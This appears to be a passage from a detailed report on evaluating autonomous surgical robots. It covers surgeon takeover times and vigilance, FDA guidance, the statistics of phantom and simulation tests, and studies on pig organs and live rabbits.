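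- Levendovics, Drexler and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness During Autonomous Vehicle Handover*, cite a range of 1.9 to 25.7 seconds for takeovers without an immediate hazard. The slowest would limit the robot to 0.2 mm/s.
- In *The influence of a color themed HMI on trust and take-over performance*, two or three participants failed to react to each of four takeover requests. The researchers had no reaction times for them, so the averages include only people who responded.

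The last result shows the risk of using an average takeover time. If takeover times were normally distributed with a mean of 1.2 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.4 seconds, one surgeon in a hundred would need more than 2.1 seconds, and the speed limit would fall to about 2.3 mm/s. Real reaction times usually have a longer tail than a normal distribution.

It is also unclear whether surgeons would take over faster or slower than drivers. A surgeon at the console is already looking at the right place, unlike a driver who is reading a phone. But the drivers usually had an alarm or a visible hazard to alert them. A controller that misidentifies a duct raises no alarm, and the surgeon may be looking at the same misleading anatomy.

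A clip can close faster than anyone can react, even if the robot approaches slowly. Before closing it, the robot could pause with the jaws in place for longer than a slow surgeon needs to take over, or it could wait for the surgeon to confirm. Requiring confirmation is safer, because a surgeon who does not intervene during a pause may agree or may not be looking.

### Whether the surgeon will notice

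A takeover time only matters if the surgeon realises that something is wrong. In its guidance on automatically controlled devices, FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023), the agency describes automation bias and loss of situational awareness, which Agler also listed, and two further problems:

- Complacency: the surgeon watches less often or less carefully, because the robot is usually right.
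- Skill degradation: after years of letting the robot place clips, the surgeon is worse at placing them.

These problems compound each other when failures are rare. Nagy and Haidegger point out that a surgeon who has lost practice may have to take over in a case the robot could not handle. Patients count on the surgeon being able to take over. In *Patients' perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery*, all participants expected the surgeon to be physically present, even if the robot performed the surgical actions, and some of the discussion was about surgeons relying too much on the robot.

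The safety layer can confuse the surgeon. In the driving study with coloured displays, the automation intervened in most takeovers, yet most participants thought they had handled them themselves. A surgeon could likewise press the stop control just after the filter has halted the robot and conclude that they had reacted in time. The screen should show clearly when the filter changes a command, and the log should record whether the filter or the surgeon acted first.

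Asking the surgeon to approve each clip site requires a decision instead of passive watching, but a surgeon who has approved 200 correct sites may approve the next one by habit. A better design might have the surgeon mark the duct before the robot shows its own choice, and let the robot proceed only if the two choices match. This takes a few seconds per clip, makes the automation less convenient, and would not catch a mistake that the surgeon and robot both make.

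### Testing the robot and the surgeon together

Levendovics and colleagues ran a driving experiment on the surgeon console of a da Vinci, which makes it a useful model for human factors testing. They attached a steering wheel to the console's hand controls and recruited 15 licensed drivers. While the simulated car drove itself for 40 to 60 seconds, each participant typed a text message with their head outside the console. An alarm then sounded three seconds before the car reached a pedestrian, who in some scenarios was in no danger. The researchers recorded collisions and the time to the first control input, and questioned participants about the scene after each scenario. In a related technique, the freeze probe, researchers stop the simulation without warning and ask participants what is in the scene and where.

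For the clip-placing robot, surgeons could supervise a long series of simulated operations in which testers had hidden a few wrong placements. The company would record how many of these the surgeons stopped, how quickly, and whether they could say which duct was in the jaws. If one placement in ten were wrong, the surgeons would soon learn to expect errors, and the test would overstate their vigilance in a hospital, where they might see one error in several hundred placements. A small sample would also leave the rate of overlooked errors uncertain. If 15 surgeons each faced one wrong placement and all stopped it, the true rate could still be 18%. The controller could then bring the jaws to the wrong duct in at most about 0.55% of operations without exceeding the risk analysis's 0.1% limit on bile duct injuries.

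### The closed-loop control guidance

The FDA has no final guidance on autonomous surgical robots. The closest is its 2023 guidance on physiologic closed-loop control, which is not binding. A robot that places clips probably falls outside that guidance's definition, because it does not regulate a variable in the patient's body as a ventilator does with blood oxygen. Much of the guidance is still relevant.

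| What the FDA recommends | A possible equivalent for the clip-placing robot |
|---|---|
| Entrance criteria, which the device needs before it starts automatic control | The surgeon has cleared the area and confirmed two structures, and the camera image is clear |
| Limits on what the device delivers | Limits on speed and force, and a barrier around the main bile duct |
| A fallback mode that does not impede the user, with time for the user to react | A safe state for each phase, and hand control that returns without a jump in the instrument's position |
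| An interface that shows the current mode and why it changed | A message such as "Stopped: duct not visible" |
| A log of mode changes, user inputs and interventions | A record of the controller's command, the filtered command and the surgeon's actions |

The comparison between a surgical robot and a drug pump is weakest when it comes to fallback. In the FDA's example, a pump that loses its sensor continues at a preset rate while it alerts the user. A surgical robot that loses its camera image cannot continue at a preset speed, so it has to stop or withdraw a short distance without relying on the image.

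The most demanding recommendation is that, if a device's instructions tell the user to recognise an unsafe condition and intervene, the manufacturer should provide test results showing that relying on the user is an adequate risk control. An instruction that the surgeon must watch the robot at all times is therefore not enough. If tests show that surgeons overlook 40% of wrong placements, for example, the manufacturer needs a further control, such as the confirmation step or a stronger safety layer.

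The FDA also suggests that trainees experience complacency and automation failures in practice sessions. In a simulator for the clip-placing robot, the simulated robot would sometimes choose the wrong duct without warning. Such practice seems worthwhile, although a session before first use may have little effect on a surgeon's habits two years later.

The guidance gives less help with the learned controller. The FDA states that it does not intend to give specific recommendations on machine learning, and advises manufacturers to discuss their design and test plans with the agency. But it asks them to describe the model, the training process and how they divided the data between training and testing, and to show that the data represent the intended patients.

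It also notes that simulation may not reveal every error that automation causes, and suggests that some human factors testing may have to be done in actual use. Testers can hide wrong placements in a simulator, but it would be unethical to make a surgical robot reach for the wrong duct in a patient. Clinical use can show only how surgeons behave while the robot works well and how they respond to the few errors that occur by chance, so most of the evidence that they can catch a serious mistake will have to come from simulated operations.

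## Testing on phantoms and in simulation: what it shows and where it falls short

After its controller had made thousands of attempts in a simulator, the clip-placing robot would make its first physical attempts on a phantom, perhaps a silicone gallbladder with its ducts and artery inside a plastic abdomen. A clip on the wrong tube there hurts nobody, so the company can run hundreds of attempts and deliberately provoke failures. Simulator and phantom tests find many defects cheaply, but they support only limited claims about how often the robot would fail in a patient, partly for statistical reasons and partly because silicone differs from living tissue.

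### Planning the study

Before testing, the company fixes the version of the whole system, including the settings around the network as well as its parameters. In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) trained a controller to remove a rabbit's appendix and compared 31 designs in simulation. In one comparison they kept the same network and changed only how many movements the robot made before planning again. Reducing this from three to one raised the share of attempts in which the instrument strained more than 10 mm from its entry point in the body wall from 19% to 69%. The study plan should therefore list the software, camera settings, control rate and safety limits as well as the parameters.

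The plan also has to define success before the first run. For the clip-placing robot, an attempt might count as a success only if the clip closes around the cystic duct, at least 3 mm from the junction with the main bile duct, within a set time and without help. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SurgVIL*, used a similar rule for a research version of the da Vinci that cuts the cystic duct or artery once the clips are on. A run succeeded only if the robot completed the cut without injuring other tissue. The researchers stopped any run that passed 40 seconds or looked likely to cause damage, and counted it as a failure.

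Scorers should not know which controller or surgeon made each attempt. In *Supervised Mixture-of-Experts for Surgical Grasping and Retraction* (Mazza, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), a study of a robot that grasps and holds the bowel for a surgeon, two medical students and a surgical resident judged the final image of each run blind, and the majority verdict was used. A final image would not be enough for scoring clip placement, because it might not show a tear the robot made earlier in the run.

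The phantoms should come from moulds that the developers never used in training, since a new cast from a training mould has the same anatomy. Scans of different patients can supply short ducts, wide ducts and ducts that run alongside the main one. Mazza and colleagues spread 20 starting positions across the camera's view and paired them with eight grasping points. They then tested with a new section of bowel, in dim light, with artificial fat hiding part of the scene, and from a slightly different camera angle.

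Testers should also inject faults, for example:

- The camera image freezes or arrives half a second late.
- Artificial blood covers part of the lens.
- Someone knocks the phantom as the jaws approach.
- The robot's position measurement is wrong by 3 mm.
- Fat hides the duct completely, so that the right response is to stop.

The plan specifies the safe state the robot should reach after each fault. The company should report the runs with faults separately, because otherwise the overall success rate depends on how many faults the testers chose to include.

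Surgeons should attempt the same task on the same phantoms as the robot, with the order of their trials and the robot's randomised. *EndoRSI* (Ng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared a learned controller for a motorised endoscope with one experienced and one novice operator. Each operator succeeded in all 21 attempts on windpipes removed from pigs, while the controller succeeded in 16. With only one operator at each level of experience, the results can't show how well operators perform in general. A fair comparison needs several surgeons and many trials. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 independent trials of each controller. Surgeons will rarely pick the wrong duct on a clean phantom, so comparing them with the robot there tests accuracy and speed better than it tests misidentification.

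### How many trials without a failure

If each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The same rule limited what the WATER trial could show about rare injuries. To show a failure rate below 1%, the company needs 299 attempts without a failure. To show a rate below 0.1%, it needs 2,995. The risk analysis allowed the jaws to surround the wrong structure in at most 0.2% of attempts, and showing that takes 1,497 attempts without a failure.

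Small studies leave the true success rate much less certain than large ones do, even when every attempt succeeds. Using a two-sided 95% interval, the true rate could be as low as 63% after eight successes in eight attempts, and as low as 83% after 20 in 20.

The methods paper *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the 3/n rule for samples larger than 30, but also raises the question of how thoroughly researchers looked for harm. If the phantom's bile ducts contain no fluid, for example, 299 trials without a bile leak are no evidence about leaks.

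A plan that allows no failures also often rejects good controllers. One that fails in 0.5% of attempts, half the 1% limit, gets through 299 trials without a failure only 22% of the time. A plan that allows one failure supports the same claim but needs 473 trials. The company has to choose between these plans before testing. If it instead changed some minor setting after each failure and started the 299 trials again, a controller that really fails in 1% of attempts would have about a 51% chance of passing at least once in 14 rounds. The company should therefore report every round to the regulator, including those it abandoned.

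### Why 300 runs may be worth 44

The formula assumes independent trials, but repeated runs on one phantom are not independent. If one silicone duct is easy for the controller to recognise, it will be easy on all 30 runs. The runs show how consistently the robot handles that duct, but little about how it would handle another.

Statisticians met the same problem in studies that assign whole classrooms or clinics to a treatment. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives the usual correction, in which m is the number of runs per phantom and ρ is the correlation between runs on the same phantom:

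effective number of trials = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With 300 runs on 10 phantoms, m, the number of runs per phantom, is 30. If ρ, the correlation between runs on the same phantom, is 0.2, the divisor is 1 + 29 × 0.2 = 6.8, so the 300 runs are equivalent to about 44 independent trials. If none of them failed, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 7%, compared with 1% for 300 independent runs. More runs on the same phantoms would hardly help, since 3,000 runs would be equivalent to about 49 independent trials, and the limit is 50 however many runs are done.

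The table shows what this means for the 0.2% limit on wrong placements, again with a correlation of 0.2 and no failures.

| Runs on each phantom | Phantoms needed | Total runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,497 | 1,497 |
| 5 | 539 | 2,695 |
| 10 | 420 | 4,200 |
| 30 | 340 | 10,200 |

No company will cast 1,497 different gallbladders, and even the cheapest plan in the table is probably impractical. A phantom study can realistically support an upper bound of a few per cent on the wrong-duct rate. The survey *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) likewise argues that evidence for claims about how robot hands handle unfamiliar objects depends on the number of objects tested rather than the number of runs.

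The correlation itself is hard to know. A study without failures gives no information about whether failures cluster, so the company has to estimate ρ from something that varies, such as the distance between the clip and the junction. If that distance has a standard deviation of 0.5 mm between phantoms and 1 mm between runs on one phantom, then

ρ = 0.5² / (0.5² + 1²) = 0.2

We don't know whether wrong placements cluster in the same way as millimetre errors. They may cluster more, because a network that misreads a duct on one run is likely to misread it on the others. Runs can also be correlated because they share an operator or a day's lighting. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for factory robots, warns that statistical corrections for clustering can be unreliable when there are few independent runs. The safest approach is to plan for many phantoms and a few runs on each.

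### What the silicone leaves out

Even tests on a perfect sample of phantoms would not directly show how a robot performs in patients. The table lists what a standard phantom lacks and how engineers can partly make up for it.

| Missing from the phantom | What the controller does not meet | Partial substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Bleeding | Blood that hides the duct or covers the lens | Pumped coloured liquid |
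| Breathing | A duct that moves while the jaws close | A motorised platform |
| Smoke | Haze from electrical cutting nearby | Artificial fog, or haze added to the images |
| Tearing | A duct that rips when the robot pulls too hard | Force sensors, with a limit taken from tissue tests |
| Scar tissue | Structures stuck together, with no clean edge between them | Glued or stiffened layers |
| Disease | A thick, red, swollen gallbladder wall, or a stone stuck in the duct | Special moulds and colours |
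| Perfusion, the flow of blood through living tissue | Changes in colour and firmness when a vessel closes | Very little |

Phantoms and simulations cover only the variation that their designers thought of. For example, a platform that rises and falls smoothly tests the controller on smooth breathing but not on coughing.

### From phantom to tissue

In their SurgVIL experiments, Chen and colleagues measured how much these differences matter. They trained three controllers on 700 demonstrations of cutting in a gallbladder phantom: ACT, a compact network trained from scratch; π0, pre-trained on general robot data; and Gr00t-H, pre-trained on data from surgical robots. They then tested the controllers on the phantom and on gallbladders removed from the body. In the "abnormal" tissue, the duct and artery had swapped positions or the researchers had not fully cleared them. The researchers also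 trained a second version of each controller, adding 700 clips of surgical video with estimated instrument movements.

| Controller and training data | Phantom | Normal tissue | Abnormal tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT, phantom only | 16/20 | 3/20 | 3/20 |
| ACT, phantom and video | 17/20 | 14/20 | 10/20 |
| π0, phantom only | 10/20 | 0/20 | 2/20 |
| π0, phantom and video | 13/20 | 7/20 | 4/20 |
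| Gr00t-H, phantom only | 16/20 | 4/20 | 5/20 |
| Gr00t-H, phantom and video | 14/20 | 11/20 | 10/20 |

The fall from 16 to 3 successes is too large to be explained by chance, even with only 20 attempts. The causes of the failures are also relevant to the clip-placing robot, because the controllers trained only on phantoms misjudged depth or went to the wrong tube. A company that had tested only on the phantom would have reported an 80% success rate and seen no sign of the problem.

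In a needle pick-up task, doubling the phantom demonstrations from 500 to 1,000 raised ACT's successes on the familiar practice pad from 17 to 19 out of 20, but its successes on pig liver and gallbladder fell from one to none. With 500 video clips of tissue instead of the extra phantom demonstrations, ACT succeeded ten times on the pig organs. Most of the gain across the three networks tested disappeared when the clips' movement labels were set to zero, so images of tissue alone were not enough.

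Other controllers have lost much less performance on real tissue. The bowel-grasping robot of Mazza and colleagues, trained only on a phantom, succeeded in 17 of 20 attempts there, 13 of 20 under changed conditions and 12 of 15 on bowel from a pig. The test on pig bowel was fairly easy, because the researchers changed only the bowel and not the rest of the set-up. A surgeon also pointed to the target with an instrument, so the robot did not have to identify the anatomy. In early runs on live pigs, the controller's lack of depth perception contributed to failed grasps.

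Ng and colleagues' endoscope controller succeeded in 17 of 21 attempts on the silicone phantom on which they had developed it. With dimmer light, a smaller opening or a different endoscope, it succeeded in 13 to 15, and in one set of pig windpipes it succeeded in 16. The researchers suggest that the windpipe, which narrows towards the opening, may have guided the tip in a way that the flat silicone did not, so tissue can be easier than a phantom in some respects.

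Success fell from 80% to 15% in one of these studies, from 85% to 80% in another and from 81% to 76% in the third. A company therefore cannot know how much lower its own success rate will be on tissue than on a phantom until it tests on tissue.

### Why learning from images makes this worse

The bone-milling robot ROBODOC works from coordinates, so the colour of a plastic thigh bone has no effect on where it cuts. Its errors come from a few things an engineer can measure, such as how well the scan lines up with the bone and whether the bone shifts. If a test reproduces these, its results are likely to carry over to patients.

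A controller trained on images can respond to anything in them. The one built by Ng and colleagues received colour images of 400 by 400 pixels, or 480,000 numbers per image. During training, a controller learns to use whatever in those numbers predicts the surgeon's next movement. On a phantom, this may include the shade of the silicone, a seam from the mould or the lamp's reflection off the surface. A controller that relies on such cues can still score well on every phantom from the same workshop, but the cues are absent in a patient. Nobody can list every such cue in advance, so no phantom can rule them all out.

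Movement, by contrast, favors the learned controller, because only it can follow a duct that shifts. Tests on a static phantom therefore do not reveal the main weakness of either type of controller.

Some developers hope that pre-training on large collections of robot data will make a controller less sensitive to appearance. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found some support for this in *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery*. They compared four kinds of network on a task in which the robot grabs, pulls and releases the thread as a surgeon sews. π0, one of the pre-trained networks, performed best when the background changed. But π0 was the weakest of the three networks in the gallbladder experiments, and a later version of it completed none of 20 attempts at the bowel task, even on the phantom. Pre-trained controllers therefore still need to be tested on tissue.

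### How much of the research stops at this stage

Most published work has not gone beyond phantoms and simulation. *Intraoperative Applications of Artificial Intelligence in Robotic Surgery*, a 2023 scoping review from the University of Oxford, covered 129 studies published between 2010 and May 2022. Of these, 116 (90%) used simulation or inorganic models, nine (7%) used tissue removed from the body, four (3%) used live pigs, and none involved patients. The review included software that only assists the surgeon, for example by tracking instruments, so these figures cover AI in robotic surgery generally, not just robots that act alone.

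Newer counts look similar, although they cover different groups of studies. *Human-Robot collaboration in surgery* (Colan, Davila and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 32 studies of robots that assist a surgeon autonomously, about 70% of them on moving the camera. Of the 32, 62% tested on phantoms, 19% in simulation and 19% on tissue removed from the body. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* (Shahid, Fatima and colleagues, 2026) included 220 studies, most of them in simulation, and found no case in which a controller trained by reinforcement learning had operated autonomously inside a patient. Fewer than 3% of the applied studies reported explicit safety constraints, formal verification or an evaluation aligned with regulation.

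Phantoms also vary in quality. *Reproducibility challenges in robotic surgery*, published in 2023, examined ten papers that its reviewers considered exceptionally good. Only two used a phantom that resembled the human body, and none gave enough information for another laboratory to repeat the work.

*Multimodal Image-based Robotic Assistance and Guidance Environment (MIRAGE)* (2026) reports phantom tests of a navigation display for the da Vinci and states that they do not establish clinical effectiveness or benefit to patients. A company should include the same statement with its own phantom results, in both its regulatory file and its marketing.

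### When to believe a simulator

A simulator has a large advantage over a set of recorded images because it lets the controller move the instrument. As Yee and colleagues allowed more of their network to adjust during training, its average error on recorded movements fell from 0.152 to 0.142, but the share of simulated attempts in which the instrument moved too far from its entry point rose from 6% to 69%. The design with the lowest error on recordings was therefore one of the least safe.

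But simulators can be inaccurate. Shahid and colleagues found seven studies that tested a controller both in simulation and on a physical robot. The success rate was up to 50 percentage points lower on the physical robot, though in one comparison it was 10 points higher. One controller that moved points inside soft tissue succeeded almost always in simulation but about 73% of the time on the robot. Fast simulators often use simplified physics, which can reproduce the visible shape of stretched tissue but not how living tissue stiffens or depends on its blood supply. More accurate methods are too slow for the millions of steps that training needs.

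Developers usually vary the simulator's lighting, friction and textures at random during training, so that real conditions resemble another variation the controller has trained on. In *Visuomotor Grasping with World Models for Surgical Robots* (2025), a grasping controller trained without this variation succeeded in only 47.5% of attempts on the physical robot.

Regulators judge a simulator by what the company wants to conclude from it. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) set out the method in its 2018 standard V&V 40, and the FDA built on it in guidance that it issued in November 2023. The company works through these steps:

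1. State the question, for example whether the robot stays out of the no-go zone when the duct moves with breathing.
2. Define the context of use, meaning which part of the answer comes from the model and which from physical tests.
3. Rate the model risk. It rises with the model's influence on the decision and with the harm that a wrong decision could cause.
4. Set goals for the model's credibility that match the risk.
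5. Gather the evidence. Verification checks that the software solves its equations correctly, and validation compares its predictions with physical measurements. The company also estimates how much uncertain inputs, such as tissue stiffness, change the result.
6. Decide whether the evidence is adequate for that context of use.

The same simulator can therefore be credible for one purpose and not for another. Yee and colleagues used theirs to choose among designs before physical tests, with typical tissue stiffness values not fitted to the specimen. This was low-risk because a poor choice would have shown up in the next test. The simulator would have been a poor source for a failure rate, since it predicted excessive strain at the entry point in 19% of attempts with the chosen design, while the physical robot had none in 15 sessions on a rabbit cadaver. The simulator's ranking of the designs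 also remains partly untested, because only the winning design went on to the physical robot.

If the company wanted to replace physical tests of inflamed ducts with simulated ones, the model risk would be high. The company would have to show that the simulated tissue moves like inflamed tissue when the robot pulls it and, for a learned controller, that it also looks like inflamed tissue. Engineers who normally validate forces and displacements are less familiar with validating appearance. A good check is to run the frozen controller on matching layouts in the simulator and on the phantom, and compare the outcomes pair by pair. If both give 90% success but the failures occur on different layouts, the company cannot use the simulator to identify the dangerous anatomy.

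The FDA's guidance covers physics-based models and excludes stand-alone machine learning models, so it applies to the simulated tissue but not to the learned controller. A company whose simulator uses a neural network to generate camera images should ask the agency how it would assess those images.

Paired runs can also correct a simulator's average. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) investigates how to combine a few physical trials with many simulated ones and still obtain a valid confidence interval. Suppose a robot succeeds in 95% of 2,000 simulated attempts. The company also runs 50 layouts both ways, and the robot succeeds on 96% of them in simulation and 84% on the phantom. The simulator is 12 points too optimistic on these layouts, so the corrected estimate is 83%. The 2,000 simulated attempts reduce the uncertainty somewhat, but the size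 of the correction still depends on 50 physical runs, which are also far too few to reliably reveal an error that occurs once in 500 attempts.

### What phantoms do well

Phantoms are still necessary, and their main strength is repeatability. The company can put the same duct in the same place for the old and new versions of the controller, so a difference in outcome is more likely to come from the software. It also knows from the mould where the main bile duct lies and can measure the position of every clip to a fraction of a millimetre, whereas in a patient the surgeon would have to estimate these positions.

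Phantoms also let testers study rare faults by causing them deliberately. Suppose the camera image freezes during one operation in 1,000. If testers freeze it in 299 independent trials and the robot stops safely every time, the chance that it fails to stop after a freeze is below 1%, with 95% confidence. The risk of a freeze followed by a failure to stop is then below 1 in 100,000 operations. To reach the same bound by waiting for freezes to happen, the company would have to observe about 300,000 operations without such a failure. The calculation depends on an accurate estimate of how often freezes occur and on how closely the injected fault resembles a real one.

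Phantom tests can also reduce the use of animals by exposing dangerous faults first. One design tested by Ng and colleagues was meant to line up the endoscope with an opening and then advance it, and it looked sound on recorded data. On the silicone phantom, the endoscope lunged forward, typically within 0.15 seconds. The operator had to press the emergency stop in all 16 attempts, and the researchers abandoned the design. If they had gone straight to a live animal, the first lunge could have punctured an airway. A company that removes such faults on a phantom can keep its animal studies for questions that can't be tested on silicone, such as what the controller does when an artery starts to bleed.

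## Testing on removed tissue and in live animals

A silicone gallbladder cannot bleed or heal. To test the clip-placing robot on tissue, the company usually starts with organs from a slaughterhouse and ends with live animals.

| Setting | What it adds | What it still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Pig organs after slaughter | Real texture, colour and tearing, and differences between individuals | Blood flow, breathing, healing, human anatomy |
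| Human cadaver | Human proportions, unusual ducts, old surgical scars | Bleeding, normal colour and stiffness, healing |
| Live animal, in a study that ends with the operation (acute) | Bleeding, breathing, the reaction of living tissue to heat | Healing, human anatomy |
| Live animal that recovers (chronic, or survival, study) | Healing, infection, leaks that appear days later | Human anatomy, usually disease, large numbers |

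Slaughterhouse organs are cheap enough for the company to test on organs from dozens of animals, which is hard to match with moulded phantoms. But a gallbladder without blood flow is paler than a living one, and this can affect a controller that works from images. Cadavers are the only source of human ducts for testing before the robot is used in its first patient. Few cadavers are available, and freezing or embalming changes how the tissue moves.

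### Eight pig gallbladders at Johns Hopkins

The experiment closest to the clip-placing robot appeared in *Science Robotics* in July 2025. Kim, Chen and colleagues, mostly at Johns Hopkins University, trained a controller called SRT-H on roughly 17 hours of demonstrations and ran it on a research version of the da Vinci. The robot clipped and cut the cystic duct and the artery beside it. It did not separate the gallbladder from the liver, although news coverage often described it as removing gallbladders.

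The researchers divided this step into 17 tasks. The robot first grasped the gallbladder. Then, for each of the two tubes, it placed three clips, backing away after each one, before cutting the tube and backing away again. Two neural networks controlled the robot. The upper one turned the camera image into an instruction in words, for example to place the next clip, and the lower one turned the instruction and the images into movements.

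If an instrument was drifting off target, the upper network also replaced the task instruction with a correction, such as moving the right arm further to the right. The lower network could make these corrections because the training data included recoveries from bad positions, and it then resumed the task. A surgeon could give the same kinds of correction by voice.

The robot completed all 17 tasks on all eight gallbladders, none of which had appeared in its training data. It corrected itself repeatedly, and people helped only by changing its instruments. It was slower than an expert surgeon but achieved comparable results. The university also reported that the robot coped with changed starting positions and with dyes that made the tissue look bloody.

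A regulator could conclude that a learned controller can carry out a long sequence on real tissue that varies from one animal to the next. The failure rate is much less certain. As with eight successes on a phantom, the true success rate could be as low as 63%. Counting clips instead of gallbladders helps only a little. If clips on the same gallbladder are correlated at 0.2, as in the phantom example, the 48 clips are equivalent to 24 independent ones, and the upper bound on the rate of misplaced clips is about 12%, compared with the 0.2% allowed in the risk analysis.

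The robot's corrections also need close examination, because one made before the jaws close does no harm, but one made after a clip has closed on the wrong tube may come too late. The company should therefore report how often the first approach was wrong and when the robot detected the error. A learned network detects these errors using the same camera, so it may miss those that come from misreading the anatomy. The ducts came from healthy pigs and did not bleed or move with breathing, so the experiment does not show how well the robot would perform on an inflamed human gallbladder.

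### Six pig windpipes

An AI coding agent wrote the endoscope controller that Ng and colleagues described in October 2026, and revised it using the results of physical tests. People authorised every run and could press the emergency stop. Over four generations, successes on the silicone phantom rose from 2 to 8, 14 and finally 17 out of 21 attempts.

Between the second and third generations, the agent began to use failures as training data. It relabelled moments shortly before the end of a failed run, setting the correct forward movement to zero and keeping the recorded steering. A parallel line of controllers that learned only from its own successes never scored above 3 out of 21. The two lines also differed in their instructions and execution settings, so the researchers do not attribute the whole gap to learning from failure.

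The phantom score is a weak basis for a safety claim, because the agent had been improving the controller on that phantom. The pig tissue is a better test. The researchers froze the controller's fourth generation and ran it on two sets of three windpipes, with seven attempts per windpipe for each controller. It was the best autonomous controller on all six windpipes. In the second set, the researchers interleaved the controllers' attempts so that the order would not favor any of them. There, the fourth generation had the 16 successes already mentioned, while the other autonomous controllers had between 2 and 7.

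With a correlation of 0.2 between attempts in the same windpipe, the 21 attempts in that set are equivalent to between nine and ten independent trials, and the 95% interval for the success rate is roughly 45% to 93%. The researchers treat the six windpipes as the independent units and the repeated attempts as technical repetitions.

For a regulator, this is good evidence that the skill transfers from silicone to tissue. It is also good evidence that the controller isn't ready for patients, since both human operators succeeded every time. Unlike a living windpipe, a removed one does not cough, fill with mucus or narrow in spasm. The regulator would also have questions about the development history, because under a quality system someone at the company has to be able to explain why each version replaced the last, including when a coding agent proposed the change.

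### STAR and the first live pigs

Robots stitched bowel in live animals well before controllers learned the task from demonstrations. The Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot, or STAR, joins two cut ends of intestine, where a single loose stitch can let the contents leak into the abdomen. In 2016, Shademan and colleagues used it in open surgery on four pigs, with the bowel held outside the body. People made small adjustments during about 40% of the suturing, and the pigs survived the week of follow-up.

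Saeidi and colleagues repeated the operation through small incisions in 2022, again in four pigs that they followed for a week. STAR tracked fluorescent marks on the bowel, proposed stitching plans for the operator to choose from, and timed its work to the pauses between breaths. They measured the spacing and depth of the stitches, whether the join stayed open, and the pressure at which it leaked. They found the robot more consistent than surgeons who did the same operation by hand or with a surgeon-operated robot.

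These measurements are better than a count of completed operations because they bear on whether the bowel will heal. An outside engineer could also compare each stitch with the plan. A test in four healthy pigs can't establish a leak rate for patients, many of whom have cancer, poor blood supply or earlier radiotherapy. The results also carry over poorly to a learned controller, because STAR relied on what Yee and colleagues call "engineered planners and markers", and a learned controller may have neither.

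Learned control reached live animals later. Yee and colleagues cite 2025 work in which Long and colleagues trained controllers by reinforcement learning in simulation, then used them in a live animal to assist by holding tissue back, picking up gauze and placing clips. Yee and colleagues next tried cutting with electric current, which none of those tasks involved.

### Four live rabbits

The section on phantoms gave the simulator results from the September 2026 study of appendix surgery in rabbits. Surgeons recorded that study's training data without a robot, using ordinary hand-held instruments with a small sensor unit on each shaft. They collected 849 usable recordings from four live rabbits, 135 minutes in all. In each rabbit they rehearsed the cut many times without current and made one real cut at the end, so the controller had at most four examples of tissue burning and separating.

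The controller then operated on four other rabbits in a single day, with two general-purpose robot arms holding the instruments. In each animal, the surgeon placed the instruments, handed over control and pressed a key to indicate the current phase to the controller: approach, lift, approach for the cut, or cut. The surgeon could take over at any time.

| | Rabbit 1 | Rabbit 2 | Rabbit 3 | Rabbit 4 |
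|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller completed the operation | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Time under learned control | 34.2 s | 16.8 s | 14.7 s | None |
| Current on under learned control | 4.6 s | 3.0 s | 3.2 s | None |
| Largest sideways error at the entry point | 0.20 mm | 0.21 mm | 0.84 mm | None recorded |
| Alive after seven days | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In the fourth rabbit, the left arm was in an awkward joint position at handover. A safety limit on the joints stopped the robot before the learned controller had moved anything, and the surgeon finished by hand. The company should count this as three successes out of four rather than three out of three, because the whole system, including its set-up, treats the patient. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 19% to 99%.

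The live-animal evidence for the controller covers only 66 seconds. The safety results from that time look good, but some reflect the safety layer more than the controller. The cutting jaw was closed in all 108 samples taken while the current was on, but the software allowed current only when five conditions held, including a closed jaw. Under the controller, the entry-point error stayed far below the 5 mm limit at which the robot would have aborted. Every reading above that limit that day came while a person was steering.

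The robot could not identify the phase of the operation on its own. The researchers had built a network to recognise the phase from the video, but on a rabbit cadaver it jumped to the final phase after a median of 10.6 seconds, and in the live animals it matched the surgeon's choice in only 24.6% of control steps. The results therefore apply to a controller with a surgeon choosing the phase. In rabbits 2 and 3, only four of the six readings at handover lay within the range of the demonstrations. The controller still worked, but a company that sets such a range as an entrance criterion should decide in advance what to do when a reading falls outside it.

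Yee and colleagues conclude that a controller for live tissue has to learn from live tissue, but their evidence is weaker than this suggests. They trained versions with and without pretraining on cadaver data, and with the full live data set, pretraining made almost no difference to the error on recorded movements. But they had found that this error was a misleading guide to safety, and they never tested a controller trained only on cadavers in a live rabbit.

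The researchers retrained the controller from scratch between the cadaver and live-animal tests. The 15 cadaver sessions without excessive strain at the entry point are therefore evidence about the design, rather than about the parameters later used on the rabbits.

Rabbits were a sensible choice because pigs, the usual animals for abdominal surgery, have no appendix. A regulator could accept the study as showing that the idea works in a live animal that breathes and bleeds. It gives little basis for claims about people, in whom surgeons also have to close the stump of the appendix and often face infection. The survival result is also weak evidence. The rabbit whose operation the surgeon finished by hand survived too, and if a delayed complication affected one animal in five, there would be a 41% chance of seeing no cases among four animals.

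### What the FDA expects of an animal study

The FDA set out its recommendations in 2023, in *General Considerations for Animal Studies Intended to Evaluate Medical Devices*. They are not binding, and they cover devices in general. Applied to the clip-placing robot, the main ones look like this:

- Species. The company has to justify the animal by its anatomy and by how its tissue responds. Pigs fit human-sized instruments and have a gallbladder with a cystic duct, but the company should state how their ducts differ from human ones.
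- Device. The animals should receive the device that the company intends to use in people, or the company should explain the differences.
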